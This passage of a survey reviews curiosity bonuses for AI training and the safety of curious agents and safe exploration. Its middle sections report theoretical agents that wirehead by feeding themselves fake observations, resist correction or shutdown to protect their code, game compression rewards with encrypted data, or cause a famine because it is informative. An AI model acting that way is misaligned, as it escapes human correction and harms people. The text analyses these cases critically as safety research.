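Without the filter for unrelated text, MERCI did worse than no bonus. The model earned bonuses for odd characters, a text version of the noisy TV problem, because the count network did not distinguish them from new ideas. People had to define what counted as noise, and would have to do so again for another kind of task.

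On Spider's database queries, MERCI raised accuracy from 74.7 to 78.0 per cent and pass@16 from 82.9 to 85.6 per cent. Before GRPO training, the model's pass@16 was 94.6 per cent, so the bonus recovered less than a quarter of the drop under GRPO.

CDE and MERCI both added about two points to GRPO's average success rate. This doesn't show which is better, because the experiments used different models and mostly different tests.

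### Which unusual answers are worth having?

An unusual answer may contain a new idea or just a new mistake. In *Experience is the Best Teacher*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that bonuses such as CDE's encourage variety without considering which exploration helps the model learn. They argue that a good answer gives the model something specific to imitate, but when most attempts fail, training mainly lowers the probability of the tokens in bad answers. That probability then spreads over the rest of a huge vocabulary, most of which is irrelevant.

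Their method, HeRL, works on tasks that come with a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The model writes seven answers, and another model checks them against the list. HeRL takes the best of the answers that fell short, shows the model which items it missed, and asks for a revision. The best revision joins the group as an eighth answer. HeRL also pays a bonus to answers that could be improved:

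bonus = 0.05 × (score of the revision − score of the original)

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HeRL scored 39.7 on IFBench, which tests instruction following, compared with 31.6 for ordinary training on the same rubrics. On 500 questions from HealthBench, it scored 34.3, compared with 30.5. The improvement bonus accounted for about 3 points on IFBench and about 2.5 on HealthBench. The gains were smaller with a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

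In a separate experiment, HeRL compared ways of searching for good answers to health questions. Branching wherever the model was most uncertain about its next token found fewer good answers than random sampling, and revision guided by the rubric found more. This supports HeRL's objection to undirected exploration, but the experiment did not test CDE's or MERCI's bonus. HeRL also requires someone to write a good rubric.

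NudgeRL, from *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), steers the model by giving it strategies as hints. For each problem, another language model names two techniques, such as the Pythagorean theorem, without solving it. While practising, the model begins about half of its answers from one of these hints. A model that uses a method once in 1,000 answers needs 1,000 answers on average to try it once, but only 20 if a hint raises the rate to one in 20. NudgeRL also trains the model to produce the successful answers without the hint, since it won't have hints when people use it.

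| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Answers per problem | Average success rate on five maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 45.4% |
| GRPO | 32 | 48.7% |
| GRPO | 64 | 45.1% |
| NudgeRL | 8 | 48.9% |

NudgeRL matched GRPO's best result with a quarter of the answers and about a third of the computation. Lee and colleagues found that randomly chosen strategies worked better than the ones ranked most helpful. This complicates the objection to undirected bonuses, because variety among sensible strategies helped more than the best single piece of advice. Unlike a bonus for improbable tokens, however, the strategies restrict exploration to things a mathematician might try.

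### A comparison on equal terms

*How You Begin is How You Reason* (Xu, Chen and Chen, 2026) presents IMAX, a method that leaves the language model unchanged and trains only short prefixes, which are lists of numbers placed before the problem to influence how the model answers. Each prefix starts from a written strategy, such as setting up equations or dividing the problem into cases. A classifier predicts from each answer which prefix produced it. Training rewards correct answers and adds a small bonus when the classifier is right, which discourages the prefixes from all producing the same kind of answer.

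They also trained prefixes with MERCI's bonus, using the same models and tests. Each cell below gives the average success rate over four attempts, then the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts. Both are percentages averaged over four maths tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes, GRPO only | 36.3 / 55.0 | 42.1 / 60.9 | 35.9 / 60.4 |
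| Prefixes, MERCI's bonus | 37.0 / 56.4 | 34.4 / 59.3 | 34.5 / 61.1 |
| Prefixes, GRPO + IMAX | 38.4 / 58.0 | 44.1 / 64.7 | 36.9 / 62.3 |
| Whole model, GRPO | 38.8 / 52.3 | 44.1 / 50.8 | 53.0 / 67.4 |

IMAX beat MERCI's bonus in every comparison, and MERCI's bonus lowered the average success rate on both larger models. But MERCI was designed to train a whole model, and Xu and colleagues applied its bonus to prefixes without adjusting the bonus's weight. The result is good evidence that the bonus doesn't transfer easily, and weaker evidence against MERCI as published. On the largest model, training the whole network with ordinary GRPO worked far better than every prefix method, though it took several times as much computation.

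### Agents that use software

An agent that operates a phone or a computer has an environment again, with screens it hasn't seen and buttons whose effects it doesn't know. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, use uncertainty to decide when a phone agent should look something up. The score resembles Latent Bayesian Surprise:

1. Before an action, the model predicts a description of the next screen. Afterwards it describes the screen again, having seen it.
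2. The program measures how far the two sets of word probabilities differ. If the model gave 90 per cent to "menu" and 10 per cent to "error", and the screen reverses those figures, the difference is 0.53 bits. If the prediction was right, it is zero.
3. The program adds up these differences for each app, with weights for task difficulty and time.
4. When an app's total passes a threshold, the system searches manuals, source code and records of earlier tasks, and writes a short guide to the app for the agent to use.

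On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, the guides raised success rates by six percentage points, averaged across several models. The best version, with GPT-5, completed 88.8 per cent of the tasks. Two of the six authors work for Droidrun, whose agent they tested. The six-point gain measures the value of the guides more than that of the uncertainty score.

The score only triggers a search, and the agent receives no reward for raising it, so the noisy-TV problem does little harm here. A news feed that changes unpredictably could push the total over the threshold, but that would only cause an unnecessary search.

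JAMEL, a 2026 system, takes its novelty signal from code coverage, a record of which parts of a program have run. Software testers have long used coverage to find what their tests missed. It suits a curious agent because it ignores superficial changes. For example, a button that picks a random colour runs the same code each time, even though the screen looks different. The signal is only available where the developer can monitor the program's code. It also doesn't show whether an action is wanted, since code that deletes a user's files counts as new the first time it runs, just like code that opens a menu.

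## Would a machine that wants only knowledge be safe? Arguments since 2009

### A goal that the agent cannot fake

Most of the agents described so far use curiosity to help with a task. Some researchers have asked what would happen if curiosity were an advanced AI's only goal, and a few have argued that this would make the AI safer. One reason is that a clever enough agent with a task reward might alter the sensor that measures its success and collect the maximum reward without doing the task. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats could stimulate the reward circuits of their own brains.

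*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that has no rewards and aims only to explore its world completely. It is a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run. The agent starts with a probability for every world that a computer program could generate, then rules out the worlds that conflict with what it observes. Its score rises as it rules out more of the original probability. If eight worlds are equally likely and a door opens in only four of them, trying the door rules out half the probability. Pressing a button that does the same thing in all eight rules out nothing, so the agent tries the door.

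In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), Orseau argued that an agent cannot fake knowledge as it can fake reward. If the agent plants something in its surroundings, it already knows what it planted and learns nothing from finding it. Orseau thought that seeking knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, but he wasn't certain.

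He also admitted that the 2011 agent works only in a world without randomness. It treats each coin toss as a clue to which world it is in. Every toss halves the remaining probability, so the agent might watch static forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by rewarding information gain. They prove that the new agent doesn't mistake noise for information, and that it learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids inescapable traps where everything always looks the same, because it would have nothing to learn there. An agent rewarded only for predicting well might jump into such a trap.

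### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four ideal agents that differ only in what they try to maximise. Each can use a "delusion box", an imaginary device between the agent and the world that shows the agent whatever the agent programs it to show.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward it observes | Shows itself the maximum reward |
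| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal | Shows itself the shortest sequence that counts |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Replaces the world with something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Possible worlds ruled out | Does not use it constantly |

The reinforcement learning agent doesn't even need to be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, while ignoring it is worth at most 1 − P(1 − r), so the agent will have started using it by the time

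P > 1 ÷ (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, that is a probability of two thirds.

Ring and Orseau offer arguments for these results rather than full proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows how its environment works, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. Agents with other goals can also avoid the box. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends scoring the state of the world, as estimated by the agent's model, rather than the agent's observations. Fake observations then don't raise the score, provided the model is accurate.

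Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learning agent with the delusion box can get the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact, so in the case they analyse, its best policy is simply to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent still has to go out and learn, but it too tries to prevent changes to its code, because a damaged agent can't choose informative actions. It would therefore have a reason to resist people who wanted to correct it or switch it off. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI because it behaves as designed, but behaving as designed is not the same as being safe for people.

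### Musk's case for a maximally curious AI

Elon Musk presented the plans of his AI company, xAI, in July 2023. According to TechCentral, he wanted a "maximally curious" AI instead of one with explicitly programmed morality, and said that trying to understand the universe was the best approach to AI safety he could come up with. He expected the result to be "pro-humanity" because, as Fortune (2023) quotes him, "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together were probably less interesting than humanity.

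An objection to this kind of argument had appeared 14 years earlier, in a discussion of Schmidhuber's later theory of curiosity, which extends his idea of rewarding improvement.

### Encrypted data as a source of progress

The New Atlantis (2009) covered Schmidhuber's talk on this theory at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. In the theory, data is interesting while the learner is getting better at compressing it. Someone who discovers the rule behind a long table of numbers can store the rule instead of the table, and the reward is the space saved. Schmidhuber used the theory to explain science, art, music and humour.

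Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, was in the audience. By his account, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as a goal for AI and gave science and art as examples of what it would motivate. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could get far more compression progress by building a device that encrypts regular data with a secret key, shows the AI the encrypted data, and later reveals the key.

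A rough calculation shows why the AI gets so much reward this way. A million zeros, properly encrypted, look random, so the AI needs about a million bits to store them. Once the device reveals the key, the AI can store the key and a short program instead, perhaps 2,000 bits in all. It is rewarded for saving 998,000 bits and can start again with a new key. A scientific discovery that lets it compress a million bits of weather records by 5 per cent saves only 50,000 bits, so the AI gets more reward from the device, even though nobody else has any use for it.

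Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, raised a similar caveat about pseudorandom data, which looks random but is generated by a short program. Schmidhuber has continued to develop the theory. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, treat interestingness as a guide to where future progress is likely, which they consider important for self-improving systems. They still define interestingness by progress rather than by what people value.

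Yudkowsky's device works because the AI has limited computing power. Orseau's ideal agent could try every possible key without waiting for the device to reveal it, and would gain only the few hundred bits that the key contains. Once it understood that the device picks its keys at random, new keys would be noise. So the example doesn't apply directly to information gain in an ideal agent, but any AI that people can build will have limited computing power too. Yudkowsky's more general point still holds, because information gain doesn't depend on whether anyone values what the agent learns about.

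### From "interesting" to "protected"

The claim that people are interesting is not enough to support Musk's conclusion. He compares people with what is in the solar system now, and a curious AI would plausibly have more to learn from them than from asteroids. But the AI would also compare people with everything it could put in their place. An AI that could threaten humanity could also build new things to study, and it might learn more by turning a city's land, energy and materials into a giant laboratory.

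People would also have to stay interesting to the AI, because a bonus for information gain fades as the agent learns. Musk's best answer is that people keep inventing things. Extinction would permanently end those inventions, so a patient AI would have a reason to prevent it, though the reason would be much weaker for one that heavily discounts the future.

Even a patient AI might not need many people. The error in an estimate shrinks as 1/√n, the rule behind count bonuses, so a random sample of 1,000 people is typically enough to estimate the share who hold some opinion to within about 1.6 percentage points. Asking the other eight billion would add little. People differ in more ways than a survey can measure, but the AI's reason to keep any particular person alive still gets weaker as the number of people grows.

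Most importantly, an AI could find people interesting without caring what happens to them. A biologist may find mice fascinating and still dissect them. Harmful experiments can also be the most informative. Suppose all of an AI's models make the same prediction about a city in an ordinary year, but half predict that the city would recover from a famine and half that it wouldn't. Watching an ordinary year would give the AI no information, while causing a famine would give it one bit, so an AI with no goal but curiosity would cause the famine.

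Musk's argument therefore gives a curious AI some reason not to wipe out humanity, at least for a while, but no reason to leave people healthy or free. For that, the AI would need a second goal or a constraint, which Musk hoped curiosity could replace.

LawZero's *The Scientist AI* proposes a system that has knowledge but no desires. It would answer questions, such as whether an action is likely to harm people, and could serve as a check on other AI systems. A system that doesn't act to gain knowledge has no motive to cause the famine. But it also can't run its own experiments, so it depends on data from elsewhere.

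### Why an agent that must try everything comes to harm

The objections so far are about what a curious agent would do to others. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem about what exploration does to the agent itself. It applies to "asymptotically optimal" agents, whose expected future reward eventually approaches the best they could still get from their current position, whatever world they are in. The possible worlds include every one a computer could simulate, even those whose rules change over time. The world never resets, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

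The theorem also requires what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, that in the agent's actual world no course of action leads to almost maximal rewards forever. They then prove that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will eventually be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer gets recognisable chances to destroy itself. They justify the word by pointing out that an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, would have to lose much of its normal ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

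The proof has two parts. The first shows that the agent must keep trying everything.

1. Suppose the agent presses a red button nine times and then never again, although it keeps having the chance.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical except that the tenth press leads to maximal rewards forever.
3. The agent never presses the button a tenth time, so it can't tell the two worlds apart and behaves the same way in both.
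4. In the second world, it misses those rewards forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there.

This contradicts the assumption that the agent does well in every world, so the agent must press the button infinitely many times. The same reasoning applies to any plan a computer could carry out, for any number of steps, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

The second part is simple probability. If some plan has at least a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and at most about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. With unlimited attempts, its chance of survival falls to zero.

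As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to find out whether it could fly.

The theorem covers any event, including harm to others. If the agent keeps getting chances to start a deadly fire, it will eventually start one. The result concerns agents with rewards, so it doesn't apply directly to Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents. But two known asymptotically optimal agents, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking information gain, as Orseau's agents do, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that this exploration gets them destroyed or incapacitated. An agent can't stay safe just by avoiding the traps it expects, because to be asymptotically optimal it must test whether its expectations are wrong.

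### What the theorem does not show

Real systems with curiosity bonuses have no guarantee of doing well in every computable world. The bonuses fade, designers cap or remove them, and training ends. An agent trained with RND or CDE may never try a dangerous plan, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also sets no time limit, so the harm could come on the first day or after a trillion years. In a simulator that resets after every episode, destruction isn't permanent.

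That doesn't make such systems safe, because a single experiment can do irreversible harm. The theorem rules out one kind of guarantee, but it doesn't show how often an agent without that guarantee will get into trouble.

Agents also don't have to explore forever. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that can always choose a safe action with a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives nothing until some unknown time, and a reward of 1 at every step after that. The agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that this time will never come. Trying the risky action once at the start is worthwhile, because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, less than the safe action, so the agent gives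 up. Because it may miss the larger reward, it isn't asymptotically optimal.

In the blog discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why designers shouldn't build agents that maximise expected reward under their own beliefs. Cohen replied that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its starting beliefs, so it may still pick the wrong balance between learning and safety. Another reader objected that people already know a lot about the world, for example that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, and so don't need to try everything. Cohen accepted this for physics but thought that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, an agent still has to choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. His own view was that exploration isn't safe and shouldn't be done.

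### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen recommends having a person or another trusted party explore on the agent's behalf. The 2020 paper includes an agent designed this way, Mentee, which hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor does. In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would and almost never hands over control.

Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified version of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with rewards and permanent traps. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. But only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts on its own, it follows its best guess about which actions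 earn reward, and that guess can be disastrously wrong in a new situation.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this with an agent that assumes the worst. The agent collects possible models of the world, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, β. It then picks the plan with the best worst case among those models. For example, if β is 95 per cent and the agent passes it after adding models A, B and C, it considers only those three.

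| Model of the world | Probability | Value of familiar plan | Value of new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 8% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 2% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average over all four | | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Worst case in A, B and C | | 0.5 | 0.1 |

An ordinary agent would choose the new plan because its average is higher, but the pessimistic agent chooses the familiar one. With β at 85 per cent, the pessimistic agent would drop model C and choose the new plan. Pessimism has the opposite effect to count bonuses, which make an uncertain option more attractive.

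An agent like this would learn very little by itself, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It hands over control if the mentor's result would beat its own worst case by more than a random margin. As with Mentee, its reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less.

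Cohen and Hutter's main safety result covers events that have never happened before. If the designer sets β high enough and gives the agent a suitable set of models, then with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, the agent will never cause such an event unless the mentor has caused it first. The designer doesn't need to think of the possible disasters in advance, and the mentor doesn't need to recognise them. This is an advantage over letting a person veto dangerous actions, because someone who would never accidentally cause a complicated disaster might still fail to foresee one.

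The result depends on the true world being among the agent's models. It also covers only first occurrences, so if the mentor has already caused a certain kind of accident, the result no longer rules out the agent causing another. It rules out unprecedented beneficial events as well as harmful ones, unless the mentor causes them first. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the full calculation is intractable. They suggest that practical approximations might keep its benefits, but have not proved this.

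## 2016 to 2026: exploring without causing irreversible harm

### Why better explorers can do more damage

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is a mathematical ideal, but the problem it addresses also affects real robots. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) calls this problem "safe exploration". To learn, an agent has to take actions whose consequences it doesn't understand well. In an Atari game, the worst outcome is a lost life and a lower score. A robot helicopter that tries the wrong manoeuvre may crash, and if the crash destroys it, it can't learn from the mistake.

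They also warned that sophisticated exploration could be more harmful than random actions, because the agent follows a bad plan consistently. If the 20-step corridor ended in a cliff instead of a reward, an agent choosing at random would reach the edge about once in a million attempts. A curious agent would learn to reach it because it would earn a bonus for every new step.

Engineers often program the safe response by hand. A helicopter's software can override the learned policy and climb whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

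A little prior knowledge can also prevent a lot of harm. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. A curiosity bonus depends only on what the agent would learn, so it might well be larger for buying the tiger.

### The unseen room

The unseen room in the earlier product example had a novelty of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.7, for a bonus of 0.56. Suppose that entering it has a 5 per cent chance of damaging the robot, and that damage costs 20 in the same units:

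expected value = 0.56 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.44

The robot should stay out. But if it estimates risks from its own experience and that experience includes no damage, it puts the chance of damage at zero, values the room at 0.56 and goes in.

The robot learns little about the next room's risk from visiting other rooms safely. If every new room has the same 5 per cent risk, the robot has a 51 per cent chance of getting through 13 of them unharmed. Even after 100 rooms without damage, it couldn't rule out a 3 per cent risk, because at that risk it would get through 100 rooms unharmed about one time in 20. A 3 per cent risk is enough to make the next room a bad choice, since the expected loss is 0.03 × 20 = 0.60.

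Curiosity makes the problem worse because the bonus is highest where the robot has the least data, which is also where its estimate of the danger is least reliable. The room's uncertainty of 0.7 should be treated as a warning, but the bonus raises the room's score because of it.

### A separate budget for harm

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for damage from the reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) gives two reasons why this isn't enough. First, designers can't tell in advance which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a penalty that produces a safe policy by the end of training doesn't make the agent safe during training.

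They recommended a constrained Markov decision process, which keeps harm separate from reward. The environment reports a cost as well as a reward at each step, and the designer sets a budget d:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

A common way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which trains the agent on

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

The program raises the penalty weight λ while the agent's harm is above the allowed limit and lowers it while the harm is below, so the designer chooses how much harm to allow instead of guessing a penalty.

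A budget for average cost works better for frequent small harms than for rare disasters. With a budget of 25 per episode, an agent could cause a disaster with a cost of 20,000 once in every 1,000 episodes and still comply, because the average is 20. Ray and colleagues mention stricter constraints that limit the probability of a high total cost, the average cost of the worst outcomes, or the cost in every state.

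Critics object that someone still has to write the cost function, and the agent isn't penalized for any harm it leaves out. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn costs from human judgments, just as it can learn rewards. They also expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. They reject allowing only reversible actions, because some irreversible actions are good.

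### Safety Gym: learning about danger by causing it

Ray and colleagues also released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing methods. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), described the goal as algorithms that are safe even while learning, such as one that lets a self-driving car learn to avoid accidents without having any.

In a benchmark with 18 hazardous environments, a wheeled, sliding or four-legged robot has to reach a spot, press a button or push a box. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which it enters a danger zone, knocks a fragile vase, presses the wrong button or touches another forbidden object. The layout changes every episode, so the robot can't memorize a safe route. The researchers limited the total cost to 25 per 1,000-step episode.

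They trained each method three times in every environment. The table shows averages relative to PPO, which ignored the costs.

| Method | Final task reward | Final cost above budget | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, also ignoring costs | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO, which adjusts every update to respect the budget | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO with the Lagrangian method | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
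| PPO with the Lagrangian method | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The Lagrangian agents ended up close to the cost budget, but they earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. They earned almost nothing with the four-legged robot, although it learned to walk well when training ignored costs.

All of these agents also learned about harm by causing it. Ray and colleagues point out that standard agents without a world model or a store of past experience can learn about hazards only by running into them repeatedly. Even a robot that met the budget exactly would have done something unsafe in 250,000 of its 10 million training steps. That is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable if the robot were endangering people.

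These are results from 2019. Newer benchmarks include *Safety-Gymnasium*, by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), and *CRAX* (2026), which is designed for speed.

### Expanding from a place known to be safe

A robot can avoid some of this harm if it starts somewhere safe and moves outward only as far as its measurements justify. Suppose a safety margin must stay above zero. The robot measures a margin of at least 0.9 at its starting point, and its designer knows the margin can't change by more than 0.3 per metre. Everything within 3 metres is therefore safe. If the robot goes to the edge of that area and measures a margin of at least 0.6, it can extend the safe area by another 2 metres.

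The result depends on the figure of 0.3. If the margin can really change by 0.5 per metre, it could be as low as −0.6 at the first edge.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies this idea to an agent that moves between states. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error margin with each prediction, estimates how safe nearby states are. The agent enters a new state only if that state is likely to be safe and the agent can get there and back through safe states. The second condition keeps it out of places that are harmless but have no safe exit. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the same checks to environments where actions have random outcomes.

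The program still uses curiosity by sending the agent to states where a measurement could enlarge the safe set. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which tunes the controller of a four-rotor drone, the most uncertain settings are usually on the boundary of the safe set, so picking the most uncertain safe option tends to expand the set. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that, under its assumptions, the set must grow within a limited number of trials if it can grow.

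*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that a search aimed only at finding the best option can stop expanding the safe region once that option no longer seems likely to be near the region's boundary, even if a better one lies beyond it. A search aimed only at expansion keeps testing the boundary until the boundary can't move any further, then wastes more trials measuring it very precisely. The paper's method combines the two aims.

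### The same estimate as bonus and penalty

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, bring these ideas to larger problems, including robots that see through a camera. The work appeared at a conference in 2025. ActSafe learns a world model and estimates its epistemic uncertainty, σ, for each state and action. For camera images, σ is ensemble disagreement. The program uses σ in two places:

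bonus = σ

pessimistic cost = predicted cost + λσ

The agent looks for the policy with the largest total bonus among those whose pessimistic cost stays within the budget. With a budget of 25 and λ = 2, three invented routes compare as follows:

| Route | Predicted cost | Uncertainty (bonus) | Pessimistic cost | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hall | 5 | 1 | 7 | Yes |
| Half-explored corridor | 8 | 6 | 20 | Yes |
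| Unseen room | 0 | 15 | 30 | No |

A curious agent without the penalty would choose the room, whose predicted cost is zero only because the agent has never incurred a cost there. ActSafe chooses the corridor. If what it learns there reduces its uncertainty about the room to 12, the room's pessimistic cost falls to 24 and the agent may go in. Adding uncertainty to the reward thus encourages the agent to explore unfamiliar places, while adding it to the cost discourages the agent from entering them.

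An agent with only the penalty would have no reason to explore, like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent without its mentor. The penalty alone can still be useful for training a cautious policy from old recordings.

The penalty also has to be in the right places. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) presents MICE, which adds an "intrinsic cost" because agents tend to underestimate how much harm they will cause. MICE had no constraint violations during training on one set of simulated robot tasks. In a comparison, adding a constant 5 to every cost estimate led to more violations than adding 3, so more caution everywhere didn't reliably make the agent safer.

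### What ActSafe achieved

After a fixed number of episodes driven by the bonus alone, ActSafe switches to the task reward. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, its expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the exploratory ones. They also prove that it eventually comes close to the best policy it can reach by expanding its safe set. There may be a better policy that the agent can't reach because every path to it passes through policies it can't show to be safe.

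The first experiments used a Gaussian process model on two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. ActSafe incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration. A version without the penalty did, as did OPAX, which explores without regard to safety. ActSafe's final task reward was lower than theirs.

The researchers then tested ActSafe in Safety Gym with camera images, using neural networks as the model. ActSafe violated the budget much less than earlier methods, though one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. In three harder versions with sparse rewards, ActSafe did far better than an agent without a bonus and exceeded the budget only once, in the task of reaching a spot.

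The safety constraint can make exploration faster. On a sparse-reward version of the cart task, ActSafe learned enough in a million exploratory steps to solve it, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. OPAX was slower, according to As and colleagues, because it also spent time exploring unsafe states, where there was no reward to find.

The proof doesn't cover the camera experiments because it requires a particular value of λ or something equally cautious, and in those experiments As and colleagues tuned λ by hand. They also gave every agent 200,000 steps of practice, 4 per cent of its training, without penalties for unsafe actions. If the networks' disagreement collapses in the way Young describes, the bonus and the penalty both disappear. The agent then gets no bonus for entering the unseen room, but a task reward inside could still draw it in, with no penalty to deter it.

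### Keeping a safe policy in reserve

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) criticizes ActSafe's purely exploratory phase because the agent may perform its task arbitrarily badly until that phase ends. The paper's method, SOOPER, adds the uncertainty bonus to the task reward from the start. It also needs a fallback policy that is safe but may be slow or clumsy, such as one trained in a simulator.

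Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback. If the total reaches the budget, the fallback takes over. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 10, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 12, but not one with an estimate of 16. The agent practises inside its world model. An episode there ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the agent receives only a cautious estimate of the fallback's future reward. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely do better.

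SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five simulated tasks where the researchers changed the physics after training the fallback. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres to a goal. Over five runs, SOOPER eventually earned about twice the fallback's reward, and its measured cost stayed within the budget throughout training. The car experiment is better evidence for real-world use than a simulation, though the task was small and hitting a tyre rarely causes serious harm.

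### What the guarantees take for granted

| Method | Safe starting point | Model | Cost signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian agents in Safety Gym (no guarantee during training) | None | None | The agent learns it by incurring costs |
| Safe-set expansion | Some states or settings known to be safe | Safety changes smoothly, and the error margins are right | The agent measures it as it goes |
| ActSafe | At least one safe policy | The world changes smoothly, and the error margins are right | Known in advance |
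| SOOPER | A fallback that is safe in every model the starting data allow | As for ActSafe, with known limits on how fast things change | Known in the proof, learned in the experiments |

The starting point is the hardest of these to avoid, because an agent that knows nothing can't tell a safe first step from a dangerous one. The unseen room also shows why the error margins matter. If the robot treats its lack of accidents as proof that the risk is zero, it has no uncertainty left to penalize, so even a correct uncertainty penalty has no effect.

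*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) identifies two more assumptions that are common in proofs of zero violations with a fallback, namely that the harm from any one step has a limit and that the fallback stays under the budget by a known amount. The first assumption is reasonable for a robot that could scratch a table, but much less so for one that could kill somebody.

ActSafe and SOOPER also assume that training comes in episodes, with a reset after each. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem, along with guarantees for particular states instead of the total cost. Both problems matter for irreversible harm, because nobody can reset a destroyed robot, and the average cost over many episodes can be low even if one of them destroyed the robot.

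### When simulation only postpones the danger

Simulation removes the problem if the agent will never act anywhere else, as with a program that only plays Atari games. For a robot that will later work among people, simulation prevents harm from early mistakes, but the robot can still make mistakes where the simulator differs from the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* therefore suggests learning about danger in simulation and then exploring more cautiously outside it.

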